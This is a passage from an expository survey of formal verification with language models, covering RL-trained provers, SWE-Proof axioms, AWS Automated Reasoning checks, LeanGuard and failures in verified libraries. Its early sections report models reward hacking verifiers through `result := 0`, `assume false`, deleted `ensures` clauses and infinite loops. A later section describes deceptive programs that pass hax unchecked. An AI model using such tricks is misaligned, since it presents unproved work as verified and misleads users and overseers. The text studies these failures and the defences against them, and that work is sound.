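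Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for given specifications. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. These numbers are not pass rates, because programs that compiled but did not verify earned partial credit. Tan then read the model's programs for five logged tasks. Many were very short, and they hardly changed between checkpoints.

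In a task about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative. The model's whole program was `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it. Trial and error during training uncovered this loophole, whereas a reader had to notice the similar one in the specification y = 2x in the first section.

In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function that computes the answer, ab − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal it, so the model just called the helper. Tan counts both cases as specification hacking, but only the cowbell program could mislead a user, because it is wrong and has a valid proof. The farm program is correct, and the loophole harms only training, because the model gets full reward without learning to write the algorithm. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came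 from such loopholes.

Tan responded by filtering the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. About half (1,149) passed. In a new training run on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097. The filtered tasks were harder and came from more sources, so the lower reward doesn't measure how much hacking the filter removed. In a later run, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task, using Dafny's error messages. The share of held-out tasks it could verify rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

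The later run also penalized cheating. A program that verified on the first attempt earned 1 point, while one that changed the specification or bypassed the verifier lost half a point. The usual bypass is an `assume` statement, which makes the verifier treat a condition as true from that line on. With `assume false`, everything after that line becomes provable.

The same kinds of cheating appear when a verifier selects the training examples instead of assigning a reward. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a team that used models to generate 6.9 million Rust programs with proofs that Verus accepts, then trained a smaller model on them. The models generating the programs, especially small ones, found three ways to get Verus to accept a proof that proved nothing.

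The most common approach was to change the specification. In one example, the model deleted the keyword `ensures`, which marks what a function must deliver. The conditions after it then became assumptions the function could rely on, so they were trivial to prove. This merges the two halves of the assume-guarantee contract and resembles the `smuggled` theorem in the previous section.

The second way was to insert an `assume`. One program loops through a list and returns "false" if it finds a number at or above a threshold, and "true" otherwise. Proving it correct required a loop invariant stating that all the numbers checked so far are below the threshold. The model instead wrote an `assume` after the loop stating that all the numbers in the list are below it. The program is correct and the assumption is true at that point, so tests would reveal no error. But Verus would have accepted the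 same line after a loop that skipped half of the list.

The third was an infinite loop just before the end of the program. As described earlier, partial correctness does not require termination, so any claim about the result holds if the program never finishes.

The team wrote a program to reject such proofs. It compares the specification of every function before and after the model's edits, and checks for new statements that Verus would accept without proof. Newer versions of Verus close the third loophole by requiring a proof that every loop terminates. Without these filters, according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, a model trained on its own accepted proofs would produce such proofs more and more often.

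### Rewarding specifications for what they rule out

All of these filters compare the model's output with a specification from another source. If the model's task is to write the specification, there is nothing to compare it with, and the verifier's verdict becomes nearly useless as a reward, because every program satisfies a trivial specification such as `ensures true`.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, add a test of how much a specification rules out. They run an existing program on some inputs, record its outputs and have a language model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good specification should reject the wrong ones. Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. One possible specification requires a non-empty list and promises a result at least as large as every number in it. A stronger one adds that the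 result must be in the list. The program satisfies both, but they do differently on four wrong outputs:

| List | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty | 99 | accepts | accepts |

The weak version scores 1/4 and the stronger one 3/4. To reach 4/4, a specification must also state that the result is −1 for an empty list.

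During training, a specification earns 0.05 points if the system can extract it from the model's output, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if the program verifies against it. It can earn up to 0.50 more, depending on the share of wrong outputs it rejects. Under these rules alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify would earn 0.20. The model could therefore learn to write trivial specifications before it learned to write good ones. Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving trivial specifications zero. They also give zero to any output that contains `assume` or changes the program.

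Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of verified attempts from about 5.4% to 10.4% on 232 longer programs that were not in the training data, and the share of wrong outputs its specifications rejected from 18% to 24%. These rates are low, but the older frontier model GPT-5.1 had similar ones, at 11.1% and 20%. Tests with a smaller model showed that both halves of the reward were needed. Removing the wrong-output score weakened the specifications. When the verification score was removed instead, the specifications rejected far more wrong outputs, but the programs could hardly ever be shown to meet them.

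The method treats the program's own behavior as correct, so if the program has a bug, the specification with the highest score describes the bug exactly. Lahiri's example of a faulty definition of `max`, copied from the program under test, had the same problem. Detecting a bug requires evidence from outside the code of what people wanted.

### SWE-Proof: axioms about library code

Bug reports are one source of such evidence. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) worked with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects such as Django and Matplotlib. Each comes with the developers' fix and with tests hidden from the model under evaluation. Ma and colleagues used agents to add a formal specification of the correct behavior, a formal version of the fixed code and a proof that this version meets the specification.

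They did this separately in three systems. Nagini uses an SMT solver to verify annotated Python code. Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean, also relies on a solver. The third is plain Lean, where an agent writes the proof and the kernel checks it.

A fix usually calls functions elsewhere in the project or in a library, and those functions call others. Verifying them all would be far too much work, and the source code is sometimes unavailable. Ma and colleagues therefore use an axiom to summarize a function that the fix calls but does not change. They call axioms "the boundary between what we verify and what we assume".

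One of their examples is a Matplotlib bug that could cut off part of a histogram. Matplotlib computed the plot's limits from a simplified outline that left out some points. Suppose the outline goes through (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), and simplifying it removes (1, 5). The computed height is then 1, and the peak falls outside the plot.

The specification describes the correct bounding box with two conditions:

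- Every point lies inside the box.
- Each of the four sides touches at least one point.

For the three points above, the only such box runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and from 0 to 5 vertically. Both conditions are necessary, because a box from −1000 to 1000 in both directions meets only the first, and a "box" consisting of the single point (2, 1) meets only the second.

The fixed code calls an existing function that lists the points of the outline, with a setting that turns simplification on or off. The proof relies on one axiom about it:

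```
axiom sampledVertices_keepall :
    ∀ verts, sampledVertices verts false = verts
```

With simplification off, the function returns exactly the points it received. The fixed code then starts with a box around the first point and widens it as needed for each of the others. The loop invariant is that the box is the correct one for the points so far, so at the end it is correct for all of them. (The paper's count of axioms in the released Lean files shows none for Matplotlib, so the released version of this example may differ.)

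The axiom covers only the setting that the fix uses. Suppose an agent had carelessly written that the function returns all the points under either setting. The proof for the fixed code would still succeed, but so would a proof for the buggy code, because the axiom would imply that simplification removes no points. A false axiom can still lead to a true conclusion about the fix, so a successful proof is no evidence for the axiom.

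### Testing the axioms on the real functions

The functions that these axioms describe can be run, which is a great advantage over premises about the world. For each function, an agent builds a fuzzer, a program that calls the function on many generated inputs and looks for one that violates the axiom. The axiom goes back for revision if the fuzzer finds a violation or if the verifier can't complete the proof with it. Revisions after fuzzing tend to weaken the axiom, while revisions after a failed proof tend to strengthen it. The process repeats until the axiom passes both tests. The careless axiom above would fail fuzzing because the real function drops points when simplification is on.

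An axiom may state less than the function guarantees, and often should. In a Django task, the fix calls a function that deletes a database row. The axiom allows the database to reject the deletion, but deliberately doesn't state when. If it did, the fixed code could check for that condition in advance, behave differently, and still pass verification. Ma and colleagues also forbid axioms about any function that the fix changes, because such an axiom could assert that the bug is gone.

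Across this set and a second one, SWE-bench Pro, the fuzzers recorded 25.7 million calls to real functions, and none contradicted a released axiom. This is limited evidence for the axioms, because the agents had already revised or discarded any that failed. Random inputs can also miss rare exceptions, as spot checks would with the earlier false premise x < n. The fuzzers therefore include boundary cases, but they can still miss some exceptions.

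Needing no axiom is safer, and the three systems differ a lot in how many they use. For the 500 tasks, the Nagini versions contain 264 axioms, the Velvet versions 80 and the Lean versions 3. The Django task illustrates why. Another existing function decides whether an object qualifies for a faster kind of deletion. The Lean version treats that function as an unknown and proves its theorem for every function that could take its place. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about the real function, but its proof can't use any of that function's helpful properties. Velvet versions often do something similar by treating the result of an outside call as an input.

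### The gates

Every task also has to pass a series of checks, which Ma and colleagues call gates. These are the main ones:

| Gate | What it checks | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The formal version of the fixed code meets the specification | Proof |
| Discrimination | The formal version of the old, buggy code fails to verify | Verifier's verdict |
| Mutation | Small changes to the fixed code make it fail | Verifier's verdicts on 25,457 altered programs, 99% rejected |
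| Axiom soundness | The axioms hold for the real functions, which the fix leaves alone | Fuzzing, and agents that look for counterexamples |
| Conformance | The formal version of the fixed code behaves like the real fixed code | Over 187 million generated inputs |
| Falsification | Correct programs verify and wrong ones don't | Verdicts on 23,482 programs written by agents |
| Equivalence | Each step of the formal version corresponds to a step of the real fix | An agent's review |

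Where possible, agents produce the attacks and a program decides whether they succeed. An agent that considers a specification too weak has to write a wrong program that verifies against it, and one that considers an axiom false has to find an input for which the real function violates it. This guards against false objections, but an agent can still overlook an error.

The gates support the central claim that if the formal version of a fix verifies under the axioms, and the Python code is equivalent to the formal version, then the Python code passes the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues state that this claim "is not a proof". It depends on the truth of the axioms and on the match between the formal version and the Python code, and they support both with tests and reviews. They regard the match as especially weak for Velvet and Lean, because an agent first has to translate the formal version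 back into Python, so the test compares the real code with a translation.

At least one false premise went undetected for a time. In a SWE-bench Pro task about the automation tool Ansible, the old and new code compute the same values, and the test detects only which internal function the code calls, so no specification about values can distinguish the two versions. Two of the three systems nevertheless admitted the task at first, because their formal versions of the old code produced values that the real code never does. Conformance tests would not have revealed this, since they cover only the fixed code. A later review found the error, and Ma and colleagues withdrew the task. Of the 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 could not be formalized in any of the three systems, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code.

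### What Claude Opus 4.8 left out

The agents that built these specifications could see the developers' fix. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 received only the bug report and the project's code. It had to write a specification, any axioms it needed and a program that verifies against them. Three auditor agents then examined each specification, running programs through the verifier and testing the axioms on the real functions. A specification passed if a majority of them accepted it on all five counts. These are the failure rates:

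| Fault | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An axiom is false or describes code the fix changes | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| The specification excludes valid inputs | 5.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| It rejects a correct program | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |
| It accepts a buggy version of a function it covers | 5.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| It leaves part of the required behavior unconstrained | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
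| At least one of these | 54.0% | 40.0% | 38.6% |

The low rates for axioms are encouraging, but they are calculated over all specifications, including those without axioms. In the reference versions for Nagini, only 137 of the 500 tasks have an axiom. If Opus 4.8 used axioms about as often, its 5% rate would become roughly 18% when calculated only over specifications that contain one. For Lean, where hardly any task needs an axiom, the rate is weak evidence of how well the model writes them.

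Omission, which Ma and colleagues call a lack of faithfulness, was by far the most common fault. A real fix often affects several functions. If the bounding-box error had occurred in two places and the specification described only one, a program that fixed only that one would verify but still cut off the plot. Each formal statement would be accurate, and the proof would be valid. The gap is hard to see because a reader has to notice what the specification leaves out.

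Conflicts between the bug report and the hidden test caused some of the omissions. In a scikit-learn task, the bug report describes a problem with the first value in a list of thresholds and proposes limiting the thresholds to at most 1. The developers instead set the first threshold to infinity, as the hidden test requires. Nothing in the report would lead a reader to that answer. Ma and colleagues documented such conflicts in 11 to 37 of the 500 tasks, depending on the system, too few to explain most of the failures.

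### Effects on the fixes

Writing a specification first did not help Opus 4.8 fix bugs. Its fixes passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of the tasks without a specification, and in 83.8% to 85.6% when it also had to write one and verify its work against it. With the reference specification, the pass rate rose to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the pass rate only to 88.2%.

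Specification quality did correlate with successful fixes. When the fix failed the tests, the model's own specification failed the audit 92% of the time, compared with 51% when the fix passed. Misunderstanding the bug report would cause both failures, so the correlation doesn't show that better specifications would have led to better fixes. But about half of the successful fixes came with a faulty specification, so a user could receive working code with a proof that covers only part of it.

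Passing the tests is a weak standard too. The model's unaided fixes passed the original tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks, but that share fell to 58.2% when auditor agents added new tests to distinguish them from the developers' fixes. Of the 425 fixes that passed the original tests, 134, or 31.5%, failed the new ones. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as about a quarter of the passing fixes, but their figure of 26.8 points is a share of all 500 tasks. Some of the 134 failures may be harmless, since a fix can differ from the developers' version in ways that the bug report leaves open.

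For comparison, Ma and colleagues also wrote specifications in structured English. With these, 97.8% of the model's fixes passed the hidden tests, more than with any formal specification, but only 80.0% also passed the audit. With formal specifications, between 93.6% and 95.0% passed both the tests and verification. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. However, the two groups faced different checks. The auditors compared the English group's fixes with the developers' code on any input they could think of, while the verifier compared the other group's fixes only with the formal specification. A fix can pass verification and still differ from the developers' version in behavior the specification doesn't cover. Running the same audit on both groups would show how much of the difference is due to verification.

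## A deployed service that checks answers against written policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policies. An airline could use it to catch a chatbot promising refunds that the airline's rules don't allow. AWS announced the general release in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). An SMT solver does the reasoning, but language models write both the rules it reasons from and the claims it tests.

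### From a document to a verdict

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain the service with a park's admission policy:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in fives. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
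- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

In the first stage, which runs once per policy, a language model goes through the document piece by piece and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. For example, the variable `isLowSeason` has a short English description, and one rule sets the admission fee to 0.75 times the base fee when that variable is true. The system then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The result is the policy model, whose rules the solver treats as axioms.

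People can then vet the policy model, though they don't have to. They can read its rules in SMT-LIB or template English, look at warnings about contradictory rules, and run test questions with known answers.

The second stage runs for every answer the chatbot gives. Several models (three in the published tests) each translate the question and answer into premises P and a claim C. Here P is "senior, low season, $35.40 in total" and C is "entry is not allowed". A solver then compares the translations. The confidence in a pair (P, C) is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P. The last condition is needed because a translation that contradicts P implies "if P, then C" for any C. By default, the service returns "translation ambiguous" unless all the translations agree.

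If they agree, the solver tests the claim against the policy model M:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | M implies that P is false |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open |

The service checks for "impossible" first, which protects it from contradictions. In an airline's refund policy, one rule denied refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and another granted refunds to passengers denied boarding. A passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated falls under both rules. Without the first check, the solver could prove both that this passenger gets a refund and that they don't. The service instead returned "impossible" and displayed the two rules.

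The verdict on the park answer is "satisfiable". Without credits, the visitor pays $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the discount is smaller and the fee rises to $38.125, but 15 credits cover $15 of it and cost $9. The visitor therefore spends $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, and gets in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both now old, missed this option and judged the chatbot's answer correct.

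So the chatbot's answer is wrong, and "satisfiable" is too mild a verdict. The solver would return "invalid" only if the visitor could get in regardless of how they paid, and ARc's logic cannot express "for some number of credits". A reader can still work out what happened from the two scenarios the service supplies, one with credits and one without.

### Which mistranslations lead to a wrong "valid"

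The AWS documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation "may contain errors". A "valid" verdict therefore depends on M, P and C, though not every error in them is dangerous.

One of the page's examples is the rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. If the model drops "full-time", the rule covers more people, and the service will approve an answer that promises leave to a part-timer. The earlier theorem `dropped` was harmful as a premise in the same way, because it had lost a hypothesis. If the model adds a condition that isn't in the document, the rule covers fewer people, and the service will return "satisfiable" for some correct answers. The risk is reversed when the model translates a question, because adding "full-time" when the employee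 never mentioned it can make a wrong answer valid.

The extreme case is a rule with no "if" part, such as `eligibleForParentalLeave` on its own. AWS advises against such rules because they can cause unexpected "impossible" verdicts. A rule like this can also lead the service to judge "you are eligible" valid for somebody hired yesterday.

A translation can also leave things out. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might report this as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. It will probably list the phrase as untranslated, but it never blocks anything itself, so the customer's software has to act on the warning.

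### A soundness rate

An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (wrong "valid" verdicts) / (all decisions)

The soundness rate is a frequency measured over the whole pipeline, including translation, whereas logical soundness concerns only the inference and allows no exceptions. A service that never returns "valid" has a soundness rate of 100%.

They measured the rate on 563 question-and-answer pairs about written documents. Of these, 377 were valid. They made most of the other 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or turning a yes into a no. The service judged every pair three times, using policy models that nobody had vetted. With all three translations required to agree, the 1,689 decisions were:

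| | Answer is valid | Answer is not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Service returns "valid" | 169 | 10 |
| Service returns anything else | 962 | 548 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- soundness rate: 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- false positive rate: 10/558 = 1.8% of the answers that were not valid
- recall: 169/1,131 = 14.9% of the valid answers
- wrong approvals: 10/179 = 5.6% of the "valid" verdicts

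An and colleagues chose to measure wrong approvals as a share of all requests because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in one. That is reasonable for an operator, but someone looking at an answer marked "valid" needs to know how often such answers are wrong. That rate is almost ten times the 0.6% that the soundness rate suggests. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%.

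The last rate also depends heavily on how many of the chatbot's answers are valid. In the test, two thirds were. Suppose only 10% are valid, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Out of 10,000 answers, 1,000 are valid and the service approves 149 of them. It also approves 161 of the 9,000 invalid answers, so 52% of its "valid" verdicts are wrong. The soundness rate falls only slightly, to 98.4%, which is below the 99% that An and colleagues aim for but still sounds reassuring.

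A good chatbot should give valid answers more than 10% of the time, although an answer that omits even one necessary condition doesn't count as valid. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because the service judged each pair three times and the ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers. If that rate were half as high, about a third of the approvals in the 10% example would be wrong.

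### One translation, three translations and model judges

An and colleagues ran the same test with a single translation and with model judges. Each judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the document, question and answer and gave a verdict without a solver.

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Recall | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
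| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Judge, three calls agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Judge, one call with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

ARc with three translations has the highest soundness rate of these methods, but a method can raise this rate by approving fewer answers. Randomly discarding 73% of the reasoning judge's approvals would leave about 169 correct and 13 wrong ones, for a soundness rate of 99.2%. At equal recall, ARc therefore makes 10 wrong approvals to the judge's 13, a difference that could easily be chance. Current models would probably be better than Sonnet 4.5 as both judges and translators.

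ARc returns each approval with the translation and the rules that imply the claim, so a person can find a faulty premise. These numbers don't measure that advantage over a judge, whose explanation may have nothing to do with whether its verdict is right.

### Errors that agreement does not reveal

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, helped: it removed 63% of the wrong approvals and 47% of the correct ones. But if the three translations failed independently, almost no wrong approvals would remain. One translation wrongly approved 4.8% of the answers that were not valid, so three independent ones would all do so about 0.01% of the time (0.048³). That would be fewer than one wrong approval among the 558 such answers, but the service made ten.

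An and colleagues do not analyze the ten cases individually. One likely cause is an error in the policy model, which all three translations share. For example, an employer might grant parental leave to employees who have worked there for a year and submitted form HR-101. If the policy model omits the form, the answer "you qualify, because you've worked here for two years" will pass as valid however accurately the language models translate it.

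The airline policy gives some support for this explanation. Before vetting, 2 of the 13 approvals on a set of 62 test questions were wrong. After people spent several hours vetting the policy, none of 20 approvals were wrong, and recall rose from 25% to 45.5%. The 100% soundness rate is less impressive than it looks, because only 18 of the questions had answers that were not valid, and the people had used some of the tests during vetting.

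The models may also misread an answer in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection of tests and 42% in another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. ARc is less exposed to shared errors than a majority vote because it treats disagreement as a reason to withhold a verdict, but it cannot distinguish a shared misreading from a correct translation.

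In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, some of whom work at AWS, studied wrong translations that happen to produce the right verdict. For example, writing "x < 5" instead of "x > 5" doesn't change the verdict, because both formulas are satisfiable. They collected 950 translations, 260 of them wrong in this way, and measured how well different scores separate those 260 from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The solver's verdict scores 0.5 by construction. Agreement among five samples scored 0.863, and a model trained to recognize wrong translations scored 0.961. The training labels came from a solver that compared each translation with a reference, so any mistakes in the references carry over to the model.

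Another approach checks whether a model's outputs on different tasks agree. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling have a model write a formula for each condition of a puzzle, plus one example that should satisfy the condition and one that shouldn't. A solver checks the formula against both. Suppose the condition is that Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A formula that wrongly covers only some type of machine will accept an example in which both repair televisions, which exposes the error. With GPT-4, 50 of 230 law-school puzzles passed every check, and all 50 answers were right once errors in the answer key were corrected. A condition the model has misunderstood can still pass, because the same model writes the formula and the examples.

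### Repairing policies and answers automatically

Vetting a policy takes time, and AWS has started to automate it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), customers can now have the system work out which changes a policy needs to pass the tests they have written. Because the refinement relies on these tests, a rule that is wrong only in situations they don't cover can remain in the policy, and a change made to pass one test could introduce such a rule.

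Operators can also repair answers automatically by returning the service's feedback to the chatbot and letting it try again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of this raised the share of answers marked "valid" from 9% to 46%. Many of the rewritten answers were presumably better, since they stated conditions that the first versions had left out. But each round also creates another opportunity for the service to approve a bad answer by mistake. If each check independently passed 1.8% of bad answers, 7% would pass at least one of four checks.

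The best evidence on this comes from 14 questions that the documents don't answer, so no reply should pass. After up to ten rounds, ARc approved a reply to one of them, the three-call judge approved replies to nine, and three other methods each approved replies to all 14.

### Guardrails for actions

Similar systems check what an agent does instead of what it writes. A request to refund order 17 to a certain card is already formal, with a tool name and a list of arguments, so no model has to translate it. Only the policy has to be translated. This translation happens once and can be reviewed before anybody relies on it.

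In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe LeanGuard, a guard that compares each proposed call with a policy written in Lean. They proved that any call the guard allows satisfies the policy's formal meaning. They state that this guarantee "is relative to the reviewed formal specification and its trusted inputs". A model helped draft the policies for their customer-service tests, and people corrected them by hand. At 45 rules in 583 lines, the policies are short enough to read.

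Without the guard, agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With it, they made none, as the theorem implies. The theorem does not cover how well the formal policy matches the English one. A model judge found violations of the English policy in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with the version of the guard that tells the agent why a call was refused. Some of the violations reported with the guard were the judge's mistakes. Others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy or false records of a customer's consent. The consent records are a trusted input, but in these tests a model produced them and they were not checked.

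According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), such a guarantee requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action and receive accurate facts. The paper also assumes that the policy expresses what the user wants, and notes that a language model's translation of the policy carries no formal guarantee. One of the paper's policies blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and secret data. In a standard set of attacks on agents, a policy that tracks where data came from cut the attacks' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

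Accurate facts are easier to supply for some rules than for others. A database lookup shows whether an order belongs to a customer. But one airline rule forbids booking luggage unless the customer has asked for it, and the monitor has to get that fact from the conversation, which makes interpreting language part of the trusted base again.

Checking only an agent's actions also leaves its replies unchecked. In LeanGuard's customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm through the text of a reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard and 41.0% without it. To check replies against a formal policy, a system has to translate each one into a formal language, as ARc does, and some translations will be wrong.

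## Case reports of failures in verified software and proof checkers

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure occurs in real projects, and the report usually identifies which part of the trusted base was wrong. Case reports can't provide error rates, as the experiments described so far do for particular models on particular test sets, because people publish the bugs they find but rarely the searches that found nothing, and nobody knows how many bugs remain.

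### Wrong specifications and skipped proofs

Cryspen publishes libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library written in Rust. To verify parts of it, Cryspen's developers use a tool called hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs, where they prove that the code meets a specification. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. One of these, a byte-order bug, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a counter that could overflow and restart from zero, so the library would reuse numbers that are safe to use only once.

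The other four errors were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's company traces three of them to changes that Cryspen's developers made in 2024 and 2025. Neither side attributes any of the errors to a language model, so the case is evidence about premises in general.

Two of the errors were in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers below 3329 to d bits. To decompress a number x, a program computes 3329x/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number, which it can do by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

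⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. Someone had apparently copied 1664 from compression, where it is correct because compression divides by 3329. When d is 10 and x is 1, the correct result is 3841/1024, which rounds down to 3, but the specification gives 4993/1024, which rounds down to 4.

*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, a post by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input. This is true when d is 10 or less, but when d is 11, the largest value ML-KEM uses, the two agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. These include 0 and 1, so a few spot checks at that setting could have missed the error.

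The second error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM converts polynomials to a different representation in which they are faster to multiply, but the specification added a product to ordinary polynomials without first converting it back. The third error was a false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit.

The Rust code was correct in the first two cases. The code and the specification compute different functions, so a sound verifier would have rejected any proof that they match. Symbolic Software therefore can't be right that completing the proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. F* missed the mismatch because the build files set it to accept the proofs linking the code to the specification without checking them. The false lemma was in a "slow" module, where the default settings also skipped the proofs,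 so F* used the lemma as an axiom instead of checking it first. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed both modules as fully verified.

The fourth error was in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Proofs about the version for Intel's AVX2 instructions rely on axioms, and a definition of multiplication underlying those axioms was wrong. Turning every check back on might not have revealed this, because F* accepts axioms without proof.

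Cryspen's chief research scientist replied to the first round of findings in February 2026 with *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan points out that a proof covers only the modules and properties that the documentation lists, and that users must still trust F*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. libcrux is also a young library that Cryspen has not yet fully released. Bhargavan discusses two of the bugs, takes the blame for one, and says that both were in unverified code and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far.

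The reply also describes an older verified library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. It consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from F*, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users found bugs in the unverified C more often. This is a developer's account without exact counts, but it covers far more use than libcrux has had.

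Symbolic Software published the two specification errors and the false lemma on the same day as the reply. Bhargavan's statement can still be true if "verified code" means running code with completed proofs, because none of the four errors was in running code. It isn't true of everything that Cryspen's own table marked as verified. The two companies also contradict each other about how changes are checked. Bhargavan writes that all the code must pass verification before any change to the library is merged, while Symbolic Software reports that no automated run ever turned on the slow proofs. Symbolic Software's account is more specific, since it quotes the build settings.

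Skipped proofs are a project management problem, and other projects have similar problems. Kobeissi compared libcrux with AWS's verified cryptographic library and found the same five types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether their automated builds ran those proofs.

A dishonest author could also cause a failure deliberately. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, constructed five insecure programs that compile, pass their tests and go through hax without warnings. The methods included operations that F* takes as axioms and annotations that add unproved facts to a proof. These resemble the `assume` statements that models added to Rust programs in the experiments described earlier. The five programs are not evidence that anyone has used these methods to deceive.

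### Bugs outside the theorem

Ten AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs for lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the widely used compression library zlib. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, one of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

This theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged, but lean-zip's further proofs about the compression format rule that out. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send a file that no compressor would produce.

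Claude looked for bugs in the code over a weekend. The theorems and documentation were removed first so that Claude wouldn't see that the code was verified and be discouraged. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling 105,823,818 runs, and also tried hand-made files based on known attacks. It found two bugs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

One bug was in the code lean-zip uses to read ZIP archives, and the agents had proved nothing about that code. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file. lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size, so a 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes could crash the program. The standard `unzip` program checks the figure first.

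The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program asked for an extremely large array, a calculation could overflow, causing the runtime to reserve far too little memory. When the post appeared, the bug affected every version of Lean and a fix was pending. No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because the runtime is part of the trusted base.

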